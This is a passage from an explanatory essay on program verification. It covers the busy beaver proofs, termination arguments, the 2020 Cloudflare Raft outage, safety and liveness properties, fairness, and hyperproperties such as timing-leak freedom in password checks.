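The final proof uses Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A contributor known as mxdys released the proof in the spring of 2024, drawing on two years of work by the collaboration. The proof first shows that the deciders are correct, so a machine runs forever whenever a decider returns "never halts". It then runs the enumeration and the deciders inside Coq. This originally took about 13 hours on a laptop, and now takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the statement of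 the theorem and its definitions, which take up a 121-line file.

In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate the proof, except the parts covering two difficult machines, into Lean, another proof checker. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin of the field, the proofs for these two machines followed within eleven days. The value of $S(5)$ therefore no longer depends on a single proof checker.

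### Lassos in ordinary programs

Model checkers, which are programs that check system designs automatically, also look for repeated states. A path that leads from the start into a loop is called a *lasso*. The path and the loop are both finite, but together they describe an infinite execution.

Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, use a short C program as an example. Without its error check, it works like this:

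```
a = 1
b = input
while a <= b:
    a = input
    b = (b + 1) mod 3
```

Here "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3, and every input is a whole number that is not negative. Suppose the first input is 2 and all later inputs are 0. At the start of each round, the pair $(a, b)$ takes these values:

$$(1,2) \to (0,0) \to (0,1) \to (0,2) \to (0,0) \to \cdots$$

The first pair is the path, and the next three form the loop. The program's next state depends on the input as well as the current state, so the program is not deterministic in the way a Turing machine is. An input of 9 would end the loop immediately. The lasso therefore proves only that the program can run forever, not that it always does. This still refutes the claim that the program always terminates.

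If a program has a finite number of states, every infinite execution contains a lasso. A program with $N$ states that takes $N$ steps without stopping has passed through $N+1$ states, counting the first, so at least one occurred twice. The two 32-bit variables in the example have $2^{64}$ possible pairs of values, so waiting for a repeat could take a very long time. A model checker can avoid this wait by treating the inputs as unknowns and checking whether any choice of them leads back to an earlier state.

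Chien and colleagues turn this question into one about safety. The standard way is to add a second set of variables to the program, which copies its current state into them at a moment the model checker chooses. The bad event is that the program, still running, reaches the copied state again. If the checker finds this event, it has found a lasso. If it proves that the event can never happen, a finite program must always terminate.

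Their tool translates C programs into descriptions of circuits so that it can use model checkers made for hardware. They compared it with five established tools on more than 16,000 safety and termination tasks from an annual competition for verification software. It solved the second-highest number of termination tasks, although it failed to translate almost 30 percent of all the programs.

A Turing machine can run forever without a lasso because its tape is endless. The machine with the growing block goes through infinitely many configurations and never repeats one, so it needed the more general proof.

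### A quantity that runs out

Sometimes a programmer wants to prove the opposite, that a program always stops. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is a good example:

```
while b > 0:
    a, b = b, a mod b
```

In each round, the old $b$ becomes the new $a$, and the remainder of the old $a$ divided by the old $b$ becomes the new $b$. Starting from 48 and 18, the program goes through (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and stops. The greatest common divisor is 6.

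A remainder is always smaller than the number one divides by, so $b$ becomes smaller in every round. It is also a whole number and never negative. A quantity like this cannot decrease forever, so the program stops for every pair of starting numbers. More generally, the method is to find a function $V$ that gives every state of the program a whole number, zero or more, and to show that

$$V(s') < V(s)$$

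whenever the program can go from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one round. If $V$ is $k$ at the start, the program stops after at most $k$ rounds. Floyd used decreasing quantities of this kind to prove termination in 1967.

Some programs always stop although nobody can say in advance how long they will take. In this one, $x$ and $y$ start as whole numbers that are not negative, and the user can enter any such number:

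```
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:
        y = y - 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
        y = input
```

The number of rounds has no limit known at the start, because the user may enter any number, even a trillion, when $y$ reaches 0. But the pair $(x, y)$ still decreases each round if we compare $x$ first and $y$ only when $x$ is the same, because each round lowers either $x$ or, with $x$ unchanged, $y$. The program can lower $x$ only finitely many times, and it can lower $y$ only finitely many times in between. It therefore stops whatever the user enters, as long as the user enters something each time. A tester who set a time limit would sooner or later mark a correct run as a failure.

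A termination proof, like an invariance proof, depends on an accurate description of the machine. Consider a loop that adds 1 to $i$ as long as $i$ is at most 255. In ordinary arithmetic, $256 - i$ decreases in every round, and the loop stops. But if the computer stores $i$ in eight bits, adding 1 to 255 gives 0, and the loop never stops. A model checker that models $i$ as eight bits would find the lasso.

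### Six states in late 2026

The search has now moved on to six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that the researchers keep up to date, gives a lower bound for $S(6)$ that is far too large to write in ordinary notation:

$$S(6) > 10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 10 \uparrow\uparrow 8$$

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers. For example, $10 \uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $10^{10^{10}}$. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of the second tower is a third tower of eight tens. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that runs longer than this and then halts. Running a six-state machine for any practical length of time therefore gives very little evidence that it never halts.

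On 30 October 2026 the value of $S(6)$ was still unknown, and 608 machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines as one. Researchers had run each for at least ten trillion steps. In January the count had been 1,314, according to an earlier version of the BusyBeaverWiki page. It fell from 964 to 797 in September, and that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes a large part of the month's results to the increasing use of AI solvers. It also reports that a contributor used two AI systems, Aristotle and GPT-6, to settle 21 of the 60 remaining machines in a related contest, for machines with two states and five symbols.

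Some of the remaining machines correspond to problems that look hard even to mathematicians. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces to a few rules. A number starts at 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, the counter goes up by 2 if the number is even and down by 1 if it is odd, and then the number increases by half of itself, with the half rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1. The first seven numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and they move the counter to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

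Researchers have followed these rules for $2^{38}$ rounds, about 275 billion, and the counter has risen above $2^{37}$. If even and odd numbers came up at random, like heads and tails, the chance of ever halting would be easy to work out. Let $r$ be the chance that the counter ever falls below its present value. Half the time it falls at once. Otherwise it rises by 2, and then has to fall by 3 in total, which has chance $r^3$. So

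$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}r^3$$

Because the counter tends to rise, the relevant solution is the one below 1, $r = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 0.618. To reach −1, the counter would have to fall by more than $2^{37}$ from its present height, and the chance of that is less than 1 in $10^{28{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

Hardly anyone expects Antihydra to halt. But its rules determine every one of its numbers, so they are not random, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models have predicted certain halting for machines that provably never halt. A long enough run would confirm that Antihydra halts if it does, but only a proof could show that it runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki still lists the problem as unsolved.

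## Every request is eventually answered: the Cloudflare outage of 2020

On 2 November 2020, a network switch in a Cloudflare data centre partly failed. It recovered by itself six minutes later, but the disruption it caused lasted six hours and 33 minutes. Cloudflare's worldwide network, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, kept working, but the disruption affected the dashboard and the programming interface (API) that customers use to manage their settings. In Cloudflare's own account, *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, Lianza and Snook report that the success rate of API requests fell as low as 75 percent at times, and that the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal.

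The trouble began in a cluster of three machines running etcd, a database that keeps the same data on several machines. Node 3 was the cluster's leader. Node 1 was in the rack with the faulty switch, which carried its traffic to and from node 3. Node 1 could still reach node 2, and node 2 could still reach node 3.

### How Raft chooses a leader

The machines in an etcd cluster agree on their data using a protocol called Raft, which *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes in full. One server, the leader, receives all the writes, adds them to a log and copies them to the other servers. A write takes effect once a majority of the servers have stored it.

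Raft divides time into numbered *terms*, each of which begins with an election. The leader regularly sends the others a short message, a heartbeat. A server that receives no heartbeat for a while, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, starts an election. It raises its term number by one, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. These rules apply:

- A server votes for at most one candidate in each term.
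- A candidate needs votes from a majority of all the servers.
- A server refuses its vote if its own log is more up to date than the candidate's.
- A server that learns of a higher term number adopts it. If it was the leader, it steps down.

The first two rules establish a safety property, "no term has more than one leader". Suppose two candidates in a cluster of $N$ servers both won the same term. Each would have more than $N/2$ votes, for a total of more than $N$, so at least one server must have voted twice, which the rules forbid. The proof does not depend on timing, so it holds however slow or unreliable the network is.

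The property allows a leader of term 7 and a leader of term 8 to exist at once, because news of the election may not have reached the old leader yet. But the old leader can no longer complete a write, because it would need a majority, and every majority includes a server that has moved to term 8.

The liveness property at stake on 2 November was "the cluster eventually has a leader that stays in place". Lianza and Snook write that node 1 kept starting elections and voting for itself while node 2 kept voting for node 3, and they describe the results as ties. But node 3 could win with its own vote and node 2's. By the rules in the Raft paper, its difficulty was staying in office. With made-up term numbers, and assuming that node 1 had missed at least one write, the cycle goes like this:

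1. Node 3 leads term 7. Node 1 receives no heartbeats from it and starts an election for term 8.
2. Node 2 adopts term 8 but refuses its vote, because node 1's log is out of date.
3. Node 3 sends node 2 a heartbeat, learns of term 8 from the reply and steps down.
4. Node 3 starts an election for term 9 and wins it with node 2's vote.
5. Node 1 still receives no heartbeats. It keeps starting elections, and once its term number is higher than 9, node 3 has to step down again.

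No term in this cycle has two leaders, so the safety property holds throughout. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) cites the outage as an example of the risk of *livelock*, in which the processes keep acting but make no progress. *Pre-voting in distributed consensus* (2017) describes both this risk and that of deadlock, in which all the processes wait, in Paxos, an older protocol with the same purpose. The cluster can deadlock if servers send too few of the messages that open a new round and livelock if they send too many, but neither mistake affects safety.

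### From six minutes to six hours

The etcd cluster accepted no writes until the switch recovered. That alone would have been a short interruption, but Cloudflare's database management system relied on etcd to determine which databases were healthy. At 14:45, two minutes after the switch failed, two database clusters could not report that their primary copies were working, so the management system automatically promoted a replica in each cluster to be the new primary.

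The promotions lost no data, but a defect then forced the system to rebuild all the other replicas. One database recovered quickly. The other handled authentication for the API and the dashboard, and its new primary could not carry the load alone. Engineers slowed down other work, such as sending emails, and moved API reads to a second data centre. They could not easily move the sessions of logged-in users, so the dashboard got worse while the API got better. Service returned to normal at 21:20, when the first replica was complete.

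Lianza and Snook first called the switch failure a Byzantine fault, in which a component gives different parts of a system conflicting information. In a postscript, they accept other engineers' correction that it was an omission fault, meaning that messages got lost. The difference matters because Raft does not attempt to handle Byzantine faults but is supposed to cope with lost messages. Ongaro and Ousterhout write that protocols of this kind are fully available as long as a majority of servers are running and can communicate with each other and with clients, a condition that nodes 2 and 3 met.

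Faults that cut only some of the connections in a cluster are a known danger. In *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues studied the failures that such faults caused in 12 popular systems. They found that many were catastrophic, including data loss, and that partly cutting off a single machine can be enough to cause a failure.

The Raft paper already contained a remedy for a similar problem. A server that an operator has removed from the cluster also stops receiving heartbeats and disrupts the others by starting new elections. Ongaro and Ousterhout therefore have servers ignore a request for votes if they have heard from a leader very recently. Under this rule, node 2 would have ignored node 1, and node 3 would have remained leader.

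Another remedy is *pre-voting*. Before raising its term number, a server asks the others whether they would vote for it, and proceeds only if a majority would. Kubernetes (2019), whose software relies on etcd, described pre-voting in its announcement of etcd 3.4, more than a year before the outage. Lianza and Snook do not mention it. Apache's *KIP 996*, a later proposal to add pre-voting to the messaging system Kafka, gives an example with five servers in which leadership keeps switching between two of them.

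Pre-voting can also block a necessary election. Suppose one of five servers has crashed, and the leader can reach only server B. B, C and D can all reach each other. C and D request pre-votes, but B refuses because it still receives heartbeats from the leader. The leader cannot complete a write with only B, and C and D cannot replace the leader without B's vote. To prevent this, a leader must also step down when a majority stops replying. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* argues that a good method of detecting failed leaders is enough to handle such faults without additional overhead.

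### Requests and answers

"Every request is eventually answered" is a *response* requirement. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, list it among the liveness properties that matter for programs like operating systems, for which stopping would be a failure. They use two symbols from temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The box $\Box$ means "now and forever", and the diamond $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later time". The requirement then becomes

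$$\Box(\text{request} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{answer})$$

In words, whenever there is a request, there is an answer then or later.

No prefix can refute or confirm the requirement that every request is eventually answered, and the same is true of the vending machine's "every coin is eventually followed by a drink". Suppose an engineer had saved the etcd cluster's complete record at 14:47, when a write request had been waiting for three minutes. After that, the switch might recover and the cluster might answer every request, or the elections might go on forever, leaving the request unanswered.

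A response requirement can also be weaker than it sounds. *safety and liveness*, an essay on specifying software, distinguishes "every task is eventually processed" from "eventually all the tasks are processed". If tasks arrive faster than workers can process them, every task may still be processed even though the queue never empties. Suppose two tasks arrive every second and a single worker handles one per second, in order. The thousandth task arrives after 500 seconds and then waits about 500 more, and the waiting times keep growing without limit.

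### Fairness

Most liveness claims depend on an assumption about the scheduler. If two processes share a processor and the scheduler never runs one of them, that process can't answer a request, however its program is written. Owicki and Lamport describe *fairness* as every process getting a chance to make progress, whatever the others do.

Safety proofs do not need to assume fairness. Any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite prefix of an execution, and a scheduler that has neglected a process for a finite time can still treat it fairly from then on. Any prefix with a violation that an unfair scheduler can produce could therefore also begin a fair execution, so a safety proof for all fair executions also covers the unfair ones.

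Fairness comes in two common strengths. *Weak fairness* requires that if a step remains possible from some moment on, the process keeps taking it sooner or later. *Strong fairness* requires this even if the step is only possible again and again, with interruptions:

$$\text{weak:}\quad \Diamond\Box\,\text{possible} \Rightarrow \Box\Diamond\,\text{taken}$$

$$\text{strong:}\quad \Box\Diamond\,\text{possible} \Rightarrow \Box\Diamond\,\text{taken}$$

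Here $\Diamond\Box$ means "always, from some moment on", and $\Box\Diamond$ means "infinitely often".

Lamport's tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* shows the difference between weak and strong fairness with a lock that several processes share. A process may take the lock when it is free, and returns it after use. A model checker finds an execution in which process 0 waits forever while another process repeatedly takes and returns the lock. This execution satisfies weak fairness because process 0 cannot take the lock whenever the other process holds it. Strong fairness rules the execution out, since the lock is free for process 0 to take infinitely often.

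Peterson's algorithm needs only weak fairness, provided that no process stays in its critical section forever. If A is waiting and B tries to enter again, B sets *turn* to A. B then has to wait, so A remains able to enter until it does.

Weak and strong fairness are liveness properties, so no finite record of a scheduler's choices can confirm or refute them. A proof that assumes fairness must therefore justify the assumption from the scheduler's design. For example, reading a scheduler's code can show that it runs all the processes in rotation, which gives each of them its chance.

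Raft instead depends on timing and chance. If several servers start elections at the same moment, they may split the votes so that nobody wins, and this could happen again and again. To make this less likely, each server waits a random time before it starts an election. If every election has at least some fixed chance $p$ of success, the chance of $k$ failures in a row is at most $(1-p)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows.

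Ongaro and Ousterhout tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server cluster. When all the servers waited the same length of time, elections consistently took more than ten seconds. When the waiting times varied by up to 5 milliseconds, the median interruption was 287 milliseconds. With a variation of 50 milliseconds, the longest of 1,000 interruptions lasted 513 milliseconds. These are good results for a crashed leader, but the test did not cover a leader that is still running and that one server cannot reach.

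### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "the server answers requests in the order they arrive, and answers each one eventually". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument also works directly with prefixes.

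The safety part, written $\overline{P}$ and read "P bar", contains every execution whose prefixes can all still be continued in a way that satisfies $P$:

$$\overline{P} = \{\sigma \in S^\omega : \ \forall i \geq 0\ \ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \models P\}$$

This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$:

- *It contains $P$.* If $\sigma$ satisfies $P$, each prefix of $\sigma$ has a continuation that satisfies $P$, namely the rest of $\sigma$.
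- *It is a safety property.* If $\sigma$ is not in $\overline{P}$, some prefix of $\sigma$ has no continuation that satisfies $P$. Every other execution that begins with this prefix is outside $\overline{P}$ for the same reason.
- *No smaller safety property will do.* Let $Q$ be any safety property that contains $P$. If $\sigma$ is not in $Q$, some prefix of $\sigma$ has no continuation in $Q$. It then has none in $P$ either, so $\sigma$ is not in $\overline{P}$. Therefore $Q$ contains all of $\overline{P}$.

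The liveness part $L$ contains the executions that satisfy $P$ and also all those that violate the safety part:

$$L = P \cup (S^\omega \setminus \overline{P})$$

The symbol $\cup$ means "together with", and $\setminus$ means "without". $L$ is a liveness property because any finite sequence $\alpha$ can be continued to an execution in $L$. If some execution that continues $\alpha$ satisfies $P$, that execution is in $L$. If none does, every execution that continues $\alpha$ is outside $\overline{P}$ and therefore in $L$.

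It remains to intersect the two parts. An execution in $L$ either satisfies $P$ or is outside $\overline{P}$. If it is also in $\overline{P}$, it must satisfy $P$. Since $P$ is contained in both parts, this gives

$$\overline{P} \cap L = P$$

where $\cap$ means "the executions that are in both". This completes the proof.

For the server, a prefix is beyond repair exactly if the server has answered a request while an earlier one was still open. In every other case it can answer the open requests in order, and no new ones need arrive. The safety part is therefore "the server answers requests in order". The liveness part is "if the server never breaks the order, it eventually answers every request". With two requests, there are these possibilities:

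| What the server does | Safety part | Liveness part | Whole requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1, then 2 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Answers 1, never 2 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Answers 2, then 1 | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Answers 2, never 1 | violated | satisfied | violated |

The last row may look odd because the liveness property allows an execution in which request 1 never gets an answer. The simpler liveness property "the server eventually answers every request" excludes this execution and would also give the right intersection, but the construction produces the weakest liveness property that works with $\overline{P}$.

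A tester loses nothing by testing only the safety part, because a prefix refutes $P$ exactly when it refutes $\overline{P}$. The safety part can include a prohibition that the requirement implies but doesn't state. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an example in which a number starts at 1, each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7, and it must be odd infinitely often. The last condition is a liveness property on its own. But once the number has been multiplied by an even number, it stays even forever, so the whole requirement, and therefore $\overline{P}$, forbids multiplying by 2, 4 or 6. Lamport proposes calling a liveness property a fairness property only if it adds no such prohibition to the stated safety property.

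In 1986, Alpern and Schneider showed how to construct the safety and liveness parts mechanically for any requirement that a certain kind of finite automaton can express. The safety automaton omits every state from which success is impossible and accepts any execution it can follow through the remaining states. The liveness automaton adds a state that accepts every execution that has already broken the safety part. The method splits "the program stops with a correct result" into partial correctness and termination.

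Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, if there are at least two states. Let $P$ be "drinks never outnumber coins". One liveness property is "$P$ holds, or the machine eventually shows only the state *soda*". The other is "$P$ holds, or the machine eventually shows only the state *beer*". No execution can end in both ways, so an execution that satisfies both properties must satisfy $P$. A prefix with two drinks for one coin refutes $P$ but neither liveness property. A requirement that tests can refute may therefore become untestable if someone splits it into liveness properties and tests them separately.

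### Closed and dense sets

In the topological version of the theorem, two executions are close if they agree for a long time before they first differ. Watching a run for longer narrows down which execution it could be, but never to a single one.

A set of executions is *closed* if it contains every execution that its members approach arbitrarily closely. Safety properties are exactly the closed sets. "A beer comes out sooner or later" is not closed, because it contains executions that stay idle for arbitrarily many steps before the first beer. These come arbitrarily close to the execution that stays idle forever, which is not in the set. Adding all such missing executions to $P$ gives $\overline{P}$.

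A set of executions is *dense* if it has members arbitrarily close to every execution. Fractions are likewise dense among the real numbers, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to any real number, such as $\pi$. Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, because every finite prefix can be extended to an execution that satisfies the property.

Gordon Plotkin, who suggested this description to Alpern and Schneider, was still unhappy with their definition of liveness because two liveness properties can contradict each other. For example, any prefix can be extended to satisfy "only sodas from some point on" or "only beers from some point on", but no extension satisfies both.

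### Adding a deadline

Adding a two-second deadline turns the response requirement into a safety property, so a finite record can show that it was violated. Any write that clients sent to Cloudflare's etcd cluster in the first minutes of the outage, and that waited for the switch to recover, would have violated it.

For a single request, "eventually" means "within one second, or within two, or within three", and so on without end. A tester can refute any one of these deadlines, but would have to refute all of them to refute "eventually". For an endless series of requests, requiring a single deadline for all of them is stricter than requiring that each is eventually answered. The worker with the growing queue gets to every task, but no fixed deadline holds for all of them.

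A deadline works this way only if time passes. An execution in which the clock stops at 1.9 seconds never reaches a state where the request is late, so it satisfies the safety property even though the request is never answered. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Testers usually take this condition for granted because time does pass during a real test. A test suite that fails a program after a time limit is checking a deadline, even if the program's specification doesn't set one.

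### Is "eventually" of any use?

Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, writes that safety is usually what matters, because "eventually" is "not very useful". People want a result within two seconds, which is a safety property. But he adds that a proof of liveness often counts steps or rounds of a loop, and so also proves a time limit. In Euclid's algorithm, for example, the value used to prove that it stops also limits the number of rounds. *formal methods for doing what* (2007) similarly treats the implicit time limit as a primary issue for schedulers, but still accepts "every process eventually makes progress" as a sensible abstraction.

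In the tutorial, Lamport defends liveness as a useful compromise between checking only safety and working out how long everything takes. One can model a clock, but in most applications it is not worth the effort. Understanding why a program eventually does something can also help in judging whether it does so quickly enough. Liveness also avoids the need to choose a deadline, which is partly arbitrary. A program that easily meets a two-second deadline on one computer may be unable to meet it on another. A change of hardware can therefore invalidate a proof that the program meets its deadline, while a proof that it eventually does something remains valid as long as its assumptions hold.

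The outage supports Lampson's view on monitoring. The etcd cluster regained a stable leader after minutes, and the authentication database recovered after hours, so a requirement that they recover "eventually" would have been met. Engineers could not have based an alarm on that requirement, even when a quarter of API requests were failing at the worst moments. To notice such harm, they need deadlines and limits on failure rates.

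For checking a design, however, it would have been better to ask whether every request is eventually answered. The cluster recovered because the switch did, but in a model of Raft where node 1 permanently loses its connection to node 3, the elections can go on forever. A model checker looking for a stable leader could find that cycle without anyone choosing a time limit. Ongaro and Ousterhout wrote a formal specification of Raft and a proof of its safety, but their case for availability rests on timing requirements and experiments. Tests that disturb the network can also expose bugs in real implementations. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations*, a testing company's account of its own product, reports finding bugs with a very simple workload while the tool injected realistic faults.

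Deadlines can also do damage when a system acts on them automatically. Node 1 started elections because it had received no heartbeat in time, although the leader was running. The management system likewise replaced two healthy primary databases because it had received no message from them in time. Cloudflare had been proud that such promotions were automatic and could start at a minute's notice. After the outage it changed the settings, because for at least one database the promotion could do more harm than the fault it was meant to repair.

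## A secret that must never leak: requirements no single run can violate

"The two processes never print at the same time" is a safety property. "The program never reveals the password" looks similar but often is not one, because a leak may become visible only when someone compares several runs, each harmless on its own.

### A password check that stops early

The simplest way to check a password is to compare it with the guess one character at a time and stop at the first difference:

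```
for each position i:
    if guess[i] != secret[i]:
        return "wrong"
return "right"
```

Suppose all passwords and guesses have three letters, and the password is "cat". The guess "dog" fails after one comparison and "cow" after two. Someone who knows how the check works and can time it precisely therefore learns that the password begins with c, and can find the next letter in the same way. *NIFuzz* (2025) calculates that, for a password of nine lower-case letters, an attacker needs at most 26 guesses per letter, or 234 in total, instead of $26^9$, or about 5.4 trillion. An attacker who does not know the length can often learn it from timing too. The check in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) rejects guesses of the wrong length immediately, so the first slower answer reveals the right length.

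Programmers still make this mistake. *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (2021) counts 11 reports of timing attacks submitted to HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. *vLLM vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth* (2025), an entry in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, describes a case in vLLM, a program for running large language models. vLLM took longer to check a user's access key when more of its characters were correct. A new version fixed the flaw.

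Suppose the requirement is that the time must not depend on the secret. (Nobody could ask the same of the answer. As *NIFuzz* points out, even "wrong" reveals a little about the password, and a password check has to give an answer.) Here are three runs, with the number of comparisons as the measure of time:

| Secret | Guess | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | 1 |
| cat | cow | 2 |
| dog | cow | 1 |

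No single row violates the requirement. The second run took two comparisons, but a program that always makes two comparisons could also have produced it. The first two rows together do not violate it either, because the guesses differ and the time may depend on the guess. The last two rows together do violate it, because they have the same guess but different secrets and different times.

A tester who can set the password can look for such pairs directly. *DifFuzz* (2018) describes a tool that automates this search by generating inputs and looking for the largest difference in resource use. The usual fix is to compare every character, record any difference, and answer only at the end, so that every guess takes three comparisons. *DALC-CT* (2026) explains this fix with a similar example.

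### Hyperproperties

Let $\sigma$ and $\tau$ ("tau") be two executions of the password check. The requirement is

$$\forall \sigma, \tau \in \Pi:\ \ \text{guess}(\sigma) = \text{guess}(\tau)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{time}(\sigma) = \text{time}(\tau)$$

The requirement is that any two runs with the same guess take the same time. No property $P$, meaning a set of executions, can express this. Suppose one did, so that a program met the requirement exactly when $\Pi \subseteq P$. A program with only one possible execution meets the requirement, because it has no second run that could take a different time. Every execution would therefore have to be in $P$. But then every program would meet the requirement, including the one that stops early.

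Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, therefore moved up one level. A *hyperproperty* $H$ is a set of sets of executions. It contains the complete set of executions of every acceptable program, so a program satisfies it if

$$\Pi \in H$$

Any ordinary property $P$ can also take this form, as the hyperproperty that contains all subsets of $P$.

Many requirements about secrecy are hyperproperties. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, give the example of an elevator that only Alice and Bob use. Alice lives on floor 1, and Bob wants to know whether she is at home. He calls the elevator to floor 1. If it is already there, she has gone up, and if it has to come from the ground floor, she has gone out. Bob does the same thing in both cases, but what he observes depends on what Alice did, which *noninterference* forbids. A single observation cannot show a violation,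 because an elevator that always returned to floor 1 by itself would also be there when Bob called.

### How many runs a refutation needs

Two runs are enough to refute the timing requirement. To generalize this, let $M$ be a finite set of prefixes. Write $M \leq \Pi$ if every prefix in $M$ is the beginning of some execution in $\Pi$, and $|M|$ for the number of prefixes in $M$. A hyperproperty $H$ is a *k-safety hyperproperty* if

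$$\forall \Pi \notin H:\ \exists M \leq \Pi:\ |M| \leq k\ \text{ and }\ \forall \Pi':\ M \leq \Pi' \Rightarrow \Pi' \notin H$$

The symbol $\notin$ means "not in". If a program violates $H$, it can produce some set of at most $k$ prefixes such that no program that can produce them all satisfies $H$. For $k = 1$, this is ordinary safety. The timing requirement is 2-safety. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* mentions the rule that a logic puzzle must have only one solution. That rule is also 2-safety, because two different solutions together show that a puzzle is faulty, even though neither is wrong by itself.

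Torabi Dashti and Basin use a circle to show that three runs may not be enough. Suppose a program prints one point in each run, and all the points that it can print must lie on a single circle. It prints (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Exactly one circle passes through any three points that are not on a straight line, so three such points never refute the requirement. A fourth point can. Here the circle has radius 1 and its centre at (0, 0), so (0, −1) would fit, but (0, −2) refutes the requirement. (Three different points on a straight line refute it at once, because a line meets a circle in at most two points.)

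For any $k$, some requirement takes $k+1$ runs to violate. One example is "the program has at most $k$ different outputs", if each run gives one output. For other requirements, no fixed number of runs is enough to expose every violation. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never release all the shares of a secret, even over many runs. If every secret has exactly five shares, five runs are enough to expose any violation. If a secret can have any number of shares, a finite set of runs still exposes any violation, but there is no upper limit on how large that set may need to be.

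A k-safety hyperproperty of one program is an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of it. For the password check, imagine running two copies in step with the same guess but different secrets. The bad event is a state in which one copy has finished and the other has not. With the guess "cow" and the secrets "dog" and "cat", the early-stopping check reaches such a state after one comparison. In the repaired check, both copies are always at the same position in the word. This property is an inductive invariant, so we can use the same method as for Peterson's algorithm to prove that the repaired check does not leak through the number of comparisons.

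Wayne applies the same construction in TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems. TLA+ can express requirements only on individual runs. In his example, two processes each read a counter, add 1 and write the result back. If both read before either writes, the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. Suppose either result is acceptable as long as every run gives the same one. A run that ends at 1 does not violate this requirement by itself, but a model checker given two copies of the system finds a violation in which one run ends at 1 and the other at 2.

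### An average over all runs

"The server answers every request within one second" is a safety property. "The average response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty, and no finite number of runs can refute it. As Wayne notes, someone shown a slow run can dismiss it as an outlier.

The same reply is available for any number of slow runs. Suppose a tester records three requests, which took 5, 6 and 7 seconds, an average of 6. If the server can also have a run with 100 requests that take a tenth of a second each, the average over all 103 is

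$$\frac{18 + 10}{103} \approx 0.27 \text{ seconds}$$

Clarkson and Schneider call a limit on average response time a *liveness hyperproperty*, because any finite record could come from some system that satisfies it. Fast runs do not confirm it either, since slow ones may follow. If there are infinitely many possible response times, it is not obvious how to define their average, and some sets of numbers have none.

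People usually read an average as a statement about probabilities. Torabi Dashti and Basin give the example of a rule that slot machines must pay out 95 percent. No series of losses strictly refutes the rule, but testers can check it with a known margin of error.

### What a program must be able to do

A single beer confirms the requirement "the vending machine is able to deliver a beer", but a thousand sodas in a row do not refute it, because the next drink could still be a beer.

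Being able to deliver a beer is a different requirement from the guarantee property "a beer comes out sooner or later", which must hold in every execution. The ability requires only one suitable run, so a single delivered beer confirms it for the whole machine.

Torabi Dashti and Basin call such a requirement an *obligation*. Unlike a prohibition, it remains satisfied if a system gains behaviours:

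$$\Pi \in R\ \text{ and }\ \Pi \subseteq \Pi'\ \Rightarrow\ \Pi' \in R$$

Here $R$ is the requirement, again as a set of acceptable systems. No black-box test can refute an obligation that at least one system satisfies, because the chaos system, which can show every behaviour, also satisfies it and is compatible with any record.

Dijkstra's dictum is therefore reversed for obligations. If a bug is a missing ability, tests can show the absence of bugs but never their presence. Torabi Dashti and Basin add that, as a result, *fuzz testing*, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, can hardly reveal that the developers forgot to build a feature.

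Testers nevertheless reject a coffee machine that takes a coin and gives no coffee, because they assume it is deterministic. Nobody assumes this about a slot machine, so a losing spin does not show that it cannot pay out.

The wording of a requirement does not determine its type. "The system must never do nothing" contains the word "never", but it is an obligation, because any system that can do something satisfies it. Some requirements combine both types, such as "Every input has exactly one possible output", which includes a prohibition (at most one output) and an obligation (at least one). Observing two different outputs for the same input refutes this requirement, but the absence of an output so far does not.

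### Requirements that tests can neither refute nor confirm

Other requirements are not combinations of prohibitions and obligations. Torabi Dashti and Basin give the example of a simplified form of anonymity, which requires that every output a system can give be possible for at least two different inputs. Someone who sees only the output then cannot tell which input produced it.

Suppose a clinic's program takes a patient's name and prints a code for a public list. The following table adds one possible behaviour at a time:

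| What the program can do | Anonymity |
|---|---|
| Print A for Ann | violated |
| Also print A for Ben | satisfied |
| Also print B for Cleo | violated |
| Also print B for Dan | satisfied |

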